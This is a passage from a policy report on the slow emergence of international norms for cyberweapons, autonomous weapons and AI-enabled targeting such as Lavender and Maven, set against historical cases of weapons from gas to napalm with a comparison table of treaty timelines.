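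Russia introduced a resolution on information security at the United Nations in 1998, and the General Assembly adopted it without a vote. Russia wanted a treaty, but the United States, which led in the technology, was wary of one. Like Russia, Britain had sought limits on a weapon when its rivals were ahead, supporting a ban on bombing from the air in 1907. Mazanec compares Russia's position with the Soviet Union's early campaign against nuclear weapons, which the Soviets were building at the same time. He also suspects that Russia wanted a treaty broad enough to cover foreign "propaganda", which would give governments an excuse for censorship.

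The General Assembly then handed the matter to small groups of government experts, who worked by consensus. It has set up six of them since 2003, according to the United Nations' *OEWG zero draft* (2021). The first met in 2004 and 2005 but could not agree on a report. The third agreed in 2013 that international law applies to what states do in cyberspace.

The fourth group went furthest. The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015) contains eleven norms, three of which deal with critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems:

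- A state should not intentionally damage critical infrastructure, or impair its services to the public, in breach of its obligations under international law.
- A state should protect its own critical infrastructure.
- A state should respond to appropriate requests for help from another state whose critical infrastructure is under attack, and to requests to curb attacks that come from its own territory.

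Under the other eight, states should, among other things, refrain from attacking each other's computer emergency teams, not knowingly let others use their territory for unlawful attacks, and report software flaws responsibly.

The first infrastructure norm is weaker than it looks because it covers only acts that already break international law. The experts added that the norms do not restrict anything the law otherwise allows, so an army could still attack a power station that served as a military target. The norms carry more weight because, unlike the nuclear ban, they had the support of experts from the United States, Russia, China and Israel. In December 2015, the same month as the Ukrainian power cuts, the General Assembly unanimously called on all states to be guided by the experts' report, according to UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute.

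### Breakdown and a permanent forum

The next group failed in June 2017 because the experts could not agree on whether to spell out how the right of self-defence, lawful countermeasures and the laws of war apply to cyberattacks. Cuba objected that this would help to turn cyberspace into a theatre of war. The American delegate replied that some states seemed to want freedom to act without limits. In 2018 the General Assembly set up two rival bodies: a working group open to every member, which Russia had proposed, and another small expert group, which the United States preferred. Both reached consensus in 2021 and endorsed the eleven norms, so every UN member has now accepted them at least on paper.

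A second open-ended working group ran from 2021 to 2025. In its final report, adopted on 11 July 2025, governments reaffirmed the norms and acknowledged that states had already used cyber capabilities in conflicts (United Nations, *Final report of the open-ended working group*, 2025). They also agreed to create the Global Mechanism, the UN's first permanent forum on the subject (Meyer, *Global Cyber Security*, 2026). It will hold a plenary session every year and a review conference every five years.

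In 2026 the forum has mostly dealt with procedure. Its first meeting, in March, ended without agreement on an agenda or on who would run its working groups, after Iran and Russia asked for changes (Digital Watch's *3rd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism*). The July plenary adopted the agenda. According to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, the chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, also confirmed leaders for two working groups, one on threats to critical infrastructure and one on helping states to protect it. Some governments objected to admitting several outside organisations, and others complained that these objections shut out expertise. Russia again pressed for binding agreements, according to *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) by NAMIB, a Russian information-security association.

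The working groups are due to meet from 7 to 11 December 2026. Global Partners Digital (2026), a campaign group, warns that the mechanism could stall, as its predecessor often did, if governments treat consensus as unanimity. The law is not much clearer than it was in 2017. By October 2026 only 37 states had published their view of how international law applies in cyberspace (Khotcholava, 2026, *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices*). Even so, the eleven norms have become a model for other fields, and *From Cyberspace to AI* (Lopez Conte, 2026) examines which lessons from them could apply to voluntary commitments on military AI.

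| Starting point | Year | Years until the eleven norms (2015) | Years without a treaty by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| fast16 compiled | 2005 | 10 | 21 |
| Attack on Estonia | 2007 | 8 | 19 |
| Stuxnet discovered | 2010 | 5 | 16 |
| Ukrainian power cuts | 2015 | less than 1 before | 11 |

The last column refers to a treaty that limits attacks by states, so it excludes the UN cybercrime convention, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024 and which deals with criminals. Whichever of these starting dates is used, the norms emerged during early use, the second of Renic's three stages.

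### What governments did meanwhile

On 27 June 2017, days after the expert group broke up, hackers from Russian military intelligence launched the most expensive cyberattack on record. They had hidden the software, later named NotPetya, in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. It looked like ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay, but paying did not recover the files. Within hours it spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. The Danish shipping line Maersk had to reinstall tens of thousands of computers. A White House assessment put the total damage at about $10 billion, a rough figure because many victims never published their losses. Russia denies responsibility.

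Other hackers have broken into infrastructure without shutting it down. In November 2023 a group that the United States links to Iran's Revolutionary Guards took over a controller at a water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and the staff switched to manual operation. In February 2024 American agencies reported that Chinese hackers had been inside the networks of energy, transport and water companies, in some cases for at least five years. The agencies concluded that the hackers were preparing to disrupt these services in a future crisis. China denied the accusation.

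Russia has used cyberattacks throughout its full-scale war against Ukraine. About an hour before the invasion of February 2022, hackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems, some of which Ukraine's armed forces relied on. The attack also cut off remote access to 5,800 wind turbines in Germany. In December 2023 another attack knocked out Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, with about 24 million customers.

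Several of these acts appear to breach the 2015 norms. It is harder to say how much the norms restrained governments, because that depends on attacks they decided not to carry out.

### Why restraint is hard to observe

Everyone knew that Germany had released the chlorine at Ypres, but an online attacker can hide by working through other people's computers in several countries or using a criminal gang. In a 2015 United Nations report, experts listed the difficulty of tracing attacks among the reasons cyber incidents are dangerous. They also cautioned that an attack's origin in a state's territory may not be enough to blame that state. Investigators have become better at tracing attacks, and the United States has charged named Russian officers over NotPetya. But Washington and London took nearly eight months to blame Russia publicly, and they kept much of the evidence secret.

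Secrecy also removes a sign that helps researchers detect norms about other weapons. Finnemore and Sikkink found evidence of a norm against landmines in the excuses American officials made for keeping them. Governments rarely make excuses for cyberattacks because they deny carrying them out. A denial may reflect shame, but it also protects the attacker from retaliation and keeps its methods usable, so it is weak evidence of what the attacker considers acceptable.

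Espionage and attack also begin the same way, with access to a network. The Chinese hackers in American water companies needed that access whether they meant to study the network or sabotage it later. Researchers can count the landmines a government has destroyed, but nobody outside the government can count the networks it has entered without attacking.

### Mazanec's forecast

In 2015 Brian Mazanec, a US government defence analyst, predicted that norms restraining cyberwar would have trouble emerging and might never spread. He was responding to the scholars James Forsyth and Billy Pope, who thought the great powers would have no choice but to cooperate. Mazanec based his forecast on the earlier cases of chemical and biological weapons, the bombing of cities, and nuclear weapons. He argued that a norm emerges mainly when powerful states think it serves their interests, and that China, Russia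 and the United States each expected to gain more from cyberweapons than from limits on them.

Other conditions for a norm also looked poor. Cyberweapons don't resemble any weapon that people already condemn, so campaigners have little to build a new norm on. Many states already had them, so it was too late for a ban before use. They are cheap, no single state dominates the field, and states differ over how dangerous they are. The belief that nobody can defend against cyberweapons creates interest in rules, but Mazanec thought it also makes rules fragile, because victims who can't defend themselves will want to hit back. He cited the 2012 attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco, which many saw as an Iranian response to Stuxnet. If a norm did form, he expected it to limit the use of cyberweapons rather than their development.

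Mazanec was wrong about what states would agree to. He saw no broad consensus beyond an emerging one that the laws of war apply, but that same summer the three powers he had singled out agreed on the eleven norms. His expectations about how states would behave have largely held, since none of the three has given up its cyberweapons, there is no treaty, and attacks on civilian infrastructure have continued. The norms also govern use, as he expected.

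Mazanec's reasons are less convincing than his conclusion. An Air Force Research Institute review of his book, *The Evolution of Cyber Warfare*, complains that his theory does not allow much prediction. The complaint is fair, since a forecast that norms "may never" spread is hard to refute. The nuclear case also fits his theory badly. He thinks norms form more easily when one state dominates a weapon, as the United States did after 1945, but in Nina Tannenwald's account the nuclear taboo grew largely against American wishes. He also left out landmines, where smaller states made a rule without the great powers. This omission matters less for cyberweapons, because the harm from landmines came largely from armies that a treaty could reach, whereas the states most able to wage cyberwar are the great powers.

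### Is the lack of deaths a norm?

Mazanec wrote in 2015 that no cyberattack was known to have killed anyone. Few deaths have been linked to cyberattacks since then. In the best-documented case, a London hospital trust said in 2025 that a criminal ransomware attack on its blood-testing supplier had contributed to a patient's death the year before. Some people see the lack of deadly attacks by states as a norm, since several governments could probably cause a long power cut or interfere with a water supply.

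Others think cyberweapons are less useful than people feared. Mazanec cites the political scientist Thomas Rid, who argued in 2013 that cyberattacks reduce violence by giving states a way to be aggressive without going to war, and Erik Gartzke, who doubted that cyberattacks would be decisive. Stuxnet partly supports this view. Symantec estimated that it may have taken five to ten core developers about six months, and it caused a setback at one plant. After the 2015 attack in Ukraine, the electricity companies restored power within hours.

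The war in Ukraine is the best test so far, and it supports the view that cyberweapons are of limited use. Since October 2022 Russia has bombarded Ukraine's power stations with missiles and drones, leaving millions of people without heat or light in winter. A government willing to do that can't have been holding back its hackers out of respect for civilian infrastructure. It used missiles because a destroyed transformer takes months to replace, whereas engineers can often repair the damage from a cyberattack in a day.

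The case for a norm is somewhat stronger in peacetime. If the American agencies are right, China has been able to disrupt American water and power companies for years and has not done so. It may be saving that ability for a war over Taiwan, and it may fear the response, since the United States has said since 2011 that it could answer a serious cyberattack with military force. Both are reasons of self-interest. If a norm also restrains China, it is probably the much older one against attacking another country at all. Governments seem to avoid killing people or causing great destruction on a rival's territory by any means, and to treat cyberattacks that do less harm as acceptable. With gas and nuclear weapons, by contrast, governments condemn the weapon itself, however few people it kills.

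## Autonomous weapons and AI-enabled targeting

Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) had already begun to discuss autonomous weapons when governments accepted voluntary norms for cyberattacks in 2015. They are still discussing them, and so far have agreed on general principles, a working definition and, in November 2026, a plan to draft "an instrument" that may or may not be binding.

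The Geneva talks largely leave out AI-enabled targeting, in which software proposes or ranks targets and a person formally approves each attack. Armies have reportedly used such software in Gaza and Iran.

### Older weapons that chose their own targets

In 1943 German submarines and American aircraft began using torpedoes that steered towards the sound of a propeller. American crews dropped theirs where a submarine had just dived, and the torpedo circled until it detected a propeller to follow. German crews had to dive and keep silent after firing, because the torpedo could home in on their own boat.

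The US Navy's Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, protects ships from missiles that may leave the crew only seconds to react. In automatic mode it finds an incoming object by radar, classifies it as a threat and opens fire. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the battleship *Missouri* released chaff, metal strips that confuse radar, to decoy an Iraqi missile. A Phalanx on a nearby frigate fired at the chaff and hit the *Missouri* with four rounds.

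Israel's Harpy, which it sold to China in the 1990s, comes closer to the weapons campaigners fear. It is a small unmanned aircraft that circles over an area for hours, detects radar signals and dives into the transmitter. The operator chooses the area but not the particular radar it attacks. The Red Cross has described landmines as rudimentary autonomous weapons, which would date the first use of autonomous weapons to 1862.

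Few governments at the talks want to ban ship defences, which mostly shoot at missiles on the open sea. Governments worry more about weapons that search for people or vehicles in places where civilians live, but there is much less evidence that anyone has used such weapons.

### Libya, 2020

Many accounts date the first autonomous attack to March 2020, during Libya's civil war. The government in Tripoli, with Turkish help, was driving back the forces of Khalifa Haftar. A year later the UN panel of experts monitoring the arms embargo reported that drones had "hunted down" Haftar's convoys and retreating troops. It named the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge, as one of the lethal autonomous weapons involved. It said these weapons could attack without a data link to an operator, which it called a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

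The panel described what the Kargu-2 could do but did not write that one had chosen a target by itself or killed anybody. In the same passage, it wrote that drones had "remotely engaged" the convoys, which suggests that operators were involved. Wreckage can show that an army used a Kargu-2 but not which mode it was in. The manufacturer, STM, had advertised the drone's machine-learning software, but after the report drew worldwide attention, STM's chief executive said that the Kargu could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. Libya is therefore the first widely reported case of autonomous targeting, but not a confirmed one.

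### Drones in Ukraine

In Ukraine both armies jam the radio links between drones and their pilots. Engineers responded with terminal guidance, in which the pilot marks a target on the screen and software tracks it and flies the drone the last few hundred metres, even if the link fails. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated in March 2025 that this raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent.

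Such a drone finishes an attack alone, but a person has chosen the target, so it is not an autonomous weapon as defined here. The CCW's experts use a similar description, which excludes cases in which the person planning or carrying out the attack decides on the specific target and the timing. But the hardware is almost the same in both kinds of weapon. A drone that can recognise a tank well enough to follow it mainly needs a software change to look for tanks itself.

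Some drones may already select and attack targets without an operator. In October 2023 *New Scientist* reported that a Ukrainian company, Saker, said its Scout drone had done this to Russian vehicles on a small scale. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence described a Russian drone, the V2U, that could use AI to search for and select targets. The first claim came from the drone's maker and the second from Russia's opponent in the war, and neither included a verified attack.

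Evidence from late 2026 suggests that autonomous attacks are still rare. In an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), activists say that some forces have deployed armed drones that can strike targets independently, but not widely. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) likewise describes humans as remotely in control for now. Campaigners have a strong incentive to publicise autonomous attacks, so their view that such drones remain uncommon carries some weight. However, Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) refers to growing reports of use on the battlefield, and no army publishes a count.

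Reports about drones in general are a poor guide to the spread of autonomous weapons. The UN attributes 80 per cent of this year's civilian deaths in Sudan to drones, and the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, says they have caused most of this year's casualties in Ukraine. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) cites figures of this kind as evidence of that spread, but a person with a video link flies most of these drones.

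| Possible first use | Year | Years without a treaty by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Torpedoes that home in on sound | 1943 | 83 |
| Phalanx fires on chaff in the Gulf War | 1991 | 35 |
| Kargu-2 reported in Libya | 2020 | 6 |
| Saker drone reported in Ukraine | 2023 | 3 |

The date of first use depends on the definition of an autonomous weapon. By the literal definition, autonomous attacks began in 1943 at the latest. For software that recognises vehicles or people on land, the earliest candidate is 2020, though that date may be wrong. There is no date yet for large-scale use. Because no treaty exists, each figure in the last column is a minimum.

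### From the 2013 mandate to the expert group

In April 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial killings, asked governments to suspend work on lethal autonomous robots until they had agreed on a framework. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began the same month. That November the CCW's members instructed their chair to hold an informal meeting of experts. Such meetings took place in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. At the end of 2016 the members set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts, open to every member.

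In 2019 the members endorsed eleven guiding principles, under which the law of war applies fully to autonomous weapons and humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. States should also review new weapons for legality and consider the risk that terrorists might acquire them. The principles ban nothing and do not specify how much control a person must have.

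In 2021 many states wanted the CCW's Sixth Review Conference to start negotiating a treaty, but the members instead told the group of experts to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). In November 2023 they gave the group the narrower task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", with work to finish in 2026 (United Nations, 2025).

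### The votes in New York

Supporters of a treaty also turned to the UN General Assembly, where a majority can adopt a resolution. The resolutions are not binding, but the votes show which states oppose even a mild text. The First Committee, which handles disarmament, considers a draft before it goes to the full Assembly.

| Year | Committee vote (for–against–abstaining) | Assembly vote | States against |
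|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia (Assembly) |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States (Assembly) |
| 2026 | 163–5–9 | due in December | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States (committee) |

Support has hardly changed, but the resolutions have become more demanding. The 2023 resolution asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views. The second resolution set up talks in New York that included all states for the first time, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*. In 2025 the Assembly asked the CCW's members to complete their elements "with a view to future negotiations", and in October 2026 the committee urged them to move to negotiations. The United States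 did not vote against the resolutions in the first two years. China abstained in 2025 and 2026. Russia objected from the start, arguing in 2023 that the resolution sought to undermine the CCW's work (United Nations (2023)).

In October 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the president of the Red Cross, Mirjana Spoljaric, jointly called for new international rules on autonomous weapons by 2026. No such rules have been adopted, and Guterres's term ends this December.

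### What the experts agreed

The expert group made more progress in its last three years than in its first seven. At its March 2026 session, the number of states ready to negotiate on the basis of its draft rose from over 40 to over 70 after a group of African states joined, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation. The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September.

The elements describe a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and attack a target without intervention by an operator. The measures they list for obeying the law of war include keeping such weapons under a responsible human chain of command, limiting the types of target and the duration and area of an operation, and being able to stop or disable the weapon where feasible. The measures also include steps by the state to guard against biased data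 and operators who trust the machine too readily.

To reach consensus, the group gave up the more ambitious parts. Human Rights Watch called the report "significantly watered down". Turkey accepted it only on the understanding that the elements created no new legal obligations, according to a UN transcript. The Red Cross pointed out that the experts restated general principles but could not agree on what to prohibit. The report omitted a widely supported ban on weapons whose behaviour users cannot predict. The Red Cross also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

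### The review conference of November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November with several rival plans for the next stage. On 22 October, 50 states led by Ireland, including France, Germany, Italy, Brazil and Mexico, had called for a strict negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises a report in *The Guardian*. Britain did not join them. Seven states then set out a one-year timetable in a formal paper, nine days after the United States had submitted its own paper. *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, compares these plans with the decision that the conference finally adopted.

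| Plan | Product | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Panama | new protocol | draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Draft before the conference | new protocol | draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | non-binding text | first version by end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Adopted decision | instrument, legal force undecided | report in 2028 | 10 a year |

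On the first day, Russia held up adoption of the agenda and the rules of procedure in a dispute over observers' rights, including the European Union's right to speak. The members never adopted either document, met informally all week and could not formally review the convention.

Under the consensus rule, the majority's plan to negotiate a protocol by 2028 failed that week. By Thursday evening, other delegations had proposed replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and "protocol" with "instrument or instruments". A heavily qualified new sentence implied that the text would mainly clarify or codify existing law, with new rules only "where necessary". One draft on Friday night still included "the presumption of a protocol", but that was soon removed.

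After Russia objected, the members dropped "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Løvold heard from delegates that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind. In the early hours of Saturday 21 November, the members settled on "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", using the same verb they had used in 2021 to avoid negotiating.

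The experts will meet for ten days in 2027, beginning on 1 March, and report to the CCW's annual meeting in 2028. They must set out how the law of war applies to these weapons and how states can implement it, consider whether the law needs developing, and recommend whether the members should adopt the result as a binding protocol. Because the experts must also work by consensus, either Russia or the United States can block that recommendation.

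The decision goes slightly further than the 2023 mandate because the experts will now draft the instrument itself rather than a list of elements. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could see the glass as half empty. Beatrice Fihn of Lex International, an advocacy group, said it was "pushing the can down the road".

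### Is existing law enough?

In its working paper, the United States argued that nobody had shown a need for new legal restrictions on autonomous weapons. It preferred a non-binding text because governments could apply it at once, without waiting for ratification, and revise it as technology and military practice changed. It added that autonomous functions, used properly, can reduce the danger to civilians. For example, a weapon that recognises a tank may avoid the house next door that an unguided shell would hit. A 2012 Pentagon directive already required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

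Russia also maintains that existing law covers these weapons. According to Jurist, it cited its own earlier paper, which argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns with states' defence interests. China, by contrast, proposed a ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons in 2018, but defined them as weapons that nobody can switch off and that learn beyond human expectations. That definition is so narrow that the ban would cover hardly any weapon an army would want. Japan told the UN in 2024 that it had no intention of developing lethal weapons without any human involvement, but that it wanted effective rules rather than legally binding ones. Its case depends on who would join a binding protocol, because one without the United States, China, Russia and North Korea would bind Japan without restricting its neighbours' weapons.

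The treaty's supporters reply that governments did not write the laws of war for targeting decisions made by machines. Existing law requires an attacker to distinguish civilians from soldiers and to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, but it does not specify how much a commander must know about when and where a weapon will strike. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the Red Cross, also raises a moral objection that better technology could not resolve, telling NPR that leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm is "a moral red line that we cannot cross". Others fear that the weapons will spread. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, points out that criminals and armed groups can buy or build some of them, unlike nuclear weapons.

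Between November 2024 and March 2025, UNIDIR consulted government and academic experts in The Hague, Brasília, Pretoria and Singapore (Afina, *Regional Perspectives on the Application of International Humanitarian Law*). Everyone accepted that the law of war applies to autonomous weapons, but they disagreed about whether such weapons are unlawful by nature, whether they raise new legal questions, and whether the aim should be to explain the law or change it. These disagreements weaken the claim that existing law already gives armies clear instructions. But some of them were old disagreements about the law of war in general, which a protocol on autonomous weapons would not necessarily settle.

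### Talks outside the CCW

Supporters of a treaty could now negotiate on their own, as the states that wanted bans on landmines and cluster munitions did. Løvold thinks states serious about a treaty will have to leave the CCW. Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification policy at the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen that the most committed states are increasingly prepared to do so if the CCW remains blocked. He expects their choice to depend on what the experts achieve in 2027 and 2028. The General Assembly could also start negotiations by majority vote, as it did for the nuclear ban of 2017, but its resolutions on autonomous weapons have so far directed governments back to the CCW.

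### How targeting software works

The software that has drawn the most criticism in recent wars helps choose targets but does not fire weapons. Israel's army has used at least two such systems in Gaza. The Gospel recommends buildings to attack, and Lavender marks people as possible targets. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham described Lavender in +972, an Israeli-Palestinian magazine, drawing on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers.

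By their account, analysts trained the software on surveillance data about known members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. It learned which habits these members shared, such as changing phones often or being in a chat group with a known militant. It then scored most of Gaza's population from 1 to 100 by how closely each person matched them. The army treated people above a certain score as suspected militants, so lowering the threshold produced more targets. At one point the list reached about 37,000 people.

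The officers said the army allowed routine use of Lavender for low-ranking targets after a manual check of a sample found it right about nine times in ten. If their figures are right, its list wrongly included some 3,700 people. One officer said he spent about twenty seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. Another program tracked the marked men and alerted the army when they went home, where air strikes often killed their families too.

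The army confirmed that Lavender exists but denied using AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence sources and said that analysts must examine each target independently. The officers are anonymous, but there were six of them and their accounts were detailed. Outsiders cannot determine how the army used Lavender without its records.

Even by the officers' account, Lavender is not an autonomous weapon, because a person approved every strike. Critics doubt that a person who approves a target in twenty seconds is making a real decision. Supporters of such systems reply that analysts working without them also make mistakes, and that software can search far more evidence. Speed was one of the software's attractions. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of Israel's general staff, said in 2023 that the army had once found about 50 targets a year in Gaza,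 and that a machine it used in the 2021 war had generated 100 a day.

### Maven and the war in Iran

The American equivalent grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video. Google worked on it until employees protested in 2018. The data company Palantir later built the Maven Smart System, which puts satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on one map. The system marks likely targets such as vehicles. An officer confirms a target, the system suggests which unit or aircraft could strike it, and a commander approves the attack. In February 2024 an American officer at the command responsible for the Middle East told Bloomberg that Maven had helped find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria.

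The United States used Maven on a much larger scale in the war that it and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), the system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in the southern town of Minab. Press reports citing American officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI.

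Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's AI model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026). The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November. The officials' explanations are also hard to separate, because a careful reviewer might have caught any outdated intelligence, but one who had to approve hundreds of targets a day had little time to look.

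### Voluntary declarations

No treaty negotiation covers AI-enabled targeting, but several voluntary texts do. In February 2023, at a summit on responsible military AI in The Hague, the United States introduced a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which is not legally binding. Endorsing states promise to test military AI thoroughly, train its users, have senior officials oversee its most consequential uses, and be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. More than fifty states had endorsed the declaration by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not.

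The summits that the Netherlands and South Korea started have produced their own declarations, but support from the great powers has declined. About sixty states, including the United States and China, backed a general call to action in The Hague. A similar number endorsed a more specific "blueprint for action" in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a list of twenty principles, according to Reuters. The signatories included Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine, but not the United States or China. France had started a separate declaration on keeping human control of AI-enabled weapons, which 27 states endorsed in Paris in February 2025.

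The United States also changed its position at the United Nations, voting for a General Assembly resolution on military AI in 2024 and against a similar one in 2025, which passed by 167 votes to 5. Its delegation said the 2025 text risked creating "a global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The resolution only encouraged states to study the issue and meet in Geneva to discuss it.

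### Human control of nuclear launch

Nuclear launch is the one area in which the United States and China have made the same promise. In 2022 the American government stated that a human would stay "in the loop" for every action critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, and Britain and France made similar commitments. The first draft of the American political declaration of 2023 asked other states to do the same, but the final version did not. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They did not provide a way to verify this promise or define which parts of a warning or command system it covers.

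In 2025 the General Assembly took up the question for the first time and demanded that states maintain "human control and oversight" over the systems that command nuclear weapons, including those that use AI. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The United States, Britain, France, Russia, Israel and North Korea voted against it, but China did not. Britain and France had already promised human control, so they probably objected to the UN regulating their nuclear command systems rather than to the principle.

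## The intervals compared

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 without agreeing on a treaty. Whether that is slow depends on how long it took to restrict other weapons. Campaigners and scholars usually cite gas, landmines and blinding lasers, partly because governments banned them. Submarines, napalm, weather modification and armed drones are a useful check on those examples, because governments regulated them badly, partly or not at all.

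### Four check cases

Russia proposed a ban on submarines at The Hague in 1899, and the other delegations voted it down. A Confederate submarine had sunk a Union warship in 1864, but large-scale use began in February 1915, when Germany declared the waters around Britain a war zone and threatened to sink merchant ships without warning. Under the older law of the sea, a warship had to warn a merchant ship and put its crew in safety before sinking it. A submarine that surfaced to do this was easy to ram or shell, and it had no room for the merchant crew. Governments applied the old rule to submarines anyway, in a 1922 treaty that never took effect, in the London Naval Treaty of 1930 and again in 1936. Germany joined the 1936 text within three weeks, according to the UK government's list of parties, *Procès-Verbal relating to the Rules of Submarine Warfare*. By July 1938 the text had 11 signatories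 and 37 other members (Hansard, 1938). On the day Britain declared war, Hitler ordered his submarines to obey the rules, but Germany began to loosen them within weeks. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan a few hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor. According to Watts, no major naval power kept the rules.

Harvard chemists invented napalm on 14 February 1942. American troops first used it in Sicily, in August 1943 according to HistoryNet or that December according to *What it is*, a page on the historian Robert Neer's website. The first international limit on it was the 1980 protocol on incendiary weapons, 37 years after its first use. The protocol restricts attacks near civilians but does not ban napalm's use against soldiers. The United States, napalm's main user, accepted no treaty limit on it until January 2009, when Barack Obama signed one on his first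 full day in office, as Neer told Time. That was more than 65 years after the first use, and American forces had used napalm as recently as the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

The United States also tried to use rain as a weapon in Vietnam. The CIA reportedly seeded clouds over Hue in August 1963 to dampen demonstrations. From March 1967 to July 1972 the Air Force dropped silver iodide to slow North Vietnamese traffic on the Ho Chi Minh Trail, according to MIT Technology Review's *A Change in the Weather* (2009). The Pentagon estimated that rainfall was sometimes 30 per cent above average, according to the Carnegie Council's *environmental war*, an article from the 1970s. The American public officially learned of the operation only in May 1974. The government had already renounced such methods in July 1972, and on 10 December 1976 the UN General Assembly voted by 96 to 8 to send a convention to member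 states (Federation of American Scientists, *Environmental Modification Convention*). The vote came nearly ten years after the Air Force began seeding and two and a half years after the disclosure. The treaty forbids only techniques with "widespread, long-lasting or severe" effects, so it is doubtful that it would have covered extra rain on a supply route.

Armed drones still have no treaty of their own. An American Predator fired a missile in Afghanistan in October 2001, the start of regular drone strikes in war. Lawyers generally treat an armed drone as an aircraft, so the 1977 rules on bombing apply to it. The main limits on drones themselves concern exports. In 1987 a group of supplier states set up the Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary arrangement to slow the spread of missiles and unmanned aircraft that could carry nuclear warheads. Scharre and Lamberth write that the rapid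 spread of drones has put the regime under significant strain. After 25 years without a drone treaty, there may never be one.

### The table

In this table, a treaty limit is the first treaty restricting a weapon's use in war that states adopted after large-scale use began. The interval is zero if a ban came earlier and large-scale use never followed. A full ban also covers making and keeping the weapon. Years in brackets are when treaties entered into force. Both intervals start from the beginning of large-scale use.

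| Weapon | First use | Large-scale use | First rule | Treaty limit on use | Full ban | Years to treaty limit | Years to full ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploding bullets | 1863 (in service) | none | 1868 | 1868 (1868) | none | 0 | – |
| Blinding lasers | none confirmed | none | 1995 | 1995 (1998) | none | 0 | – |
| Expanding bullets | 1898 | 1898 | 1899 | 1899 (1900) | none | 1 | – |
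| Weather modification | 1963 | 1967 | 1976 | 1976 (1978) | none | 9 | – |
| Gas | 1914 | 1915 | 1899 | 1925 (1928) | 1992 (1997) | 10 | 77 |
| Submarines | 1864 | 1915 | 1930 | 1930 (1930) | none | 15 | – |
| Napalm | 1943 | 1945 | 1980 | 1980 (1983) | none | 35 | – |
| Landmines | 1862 | 1939 | 1980 | 1980 (1983) | 1997 (1999) | 41 | 58 |
| Bombing from the air | 1849 | 1915 | 1899 | 1977 (1978) | none | 62 | – |
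| Cluster munitions | 1840 | 1945 | 2008 | 2008 (2010) | 2008 (2010) | 63 | 63 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | 1945 | 1963 | 2017 (2021) | 2017 (2021) | 72 | 72 |
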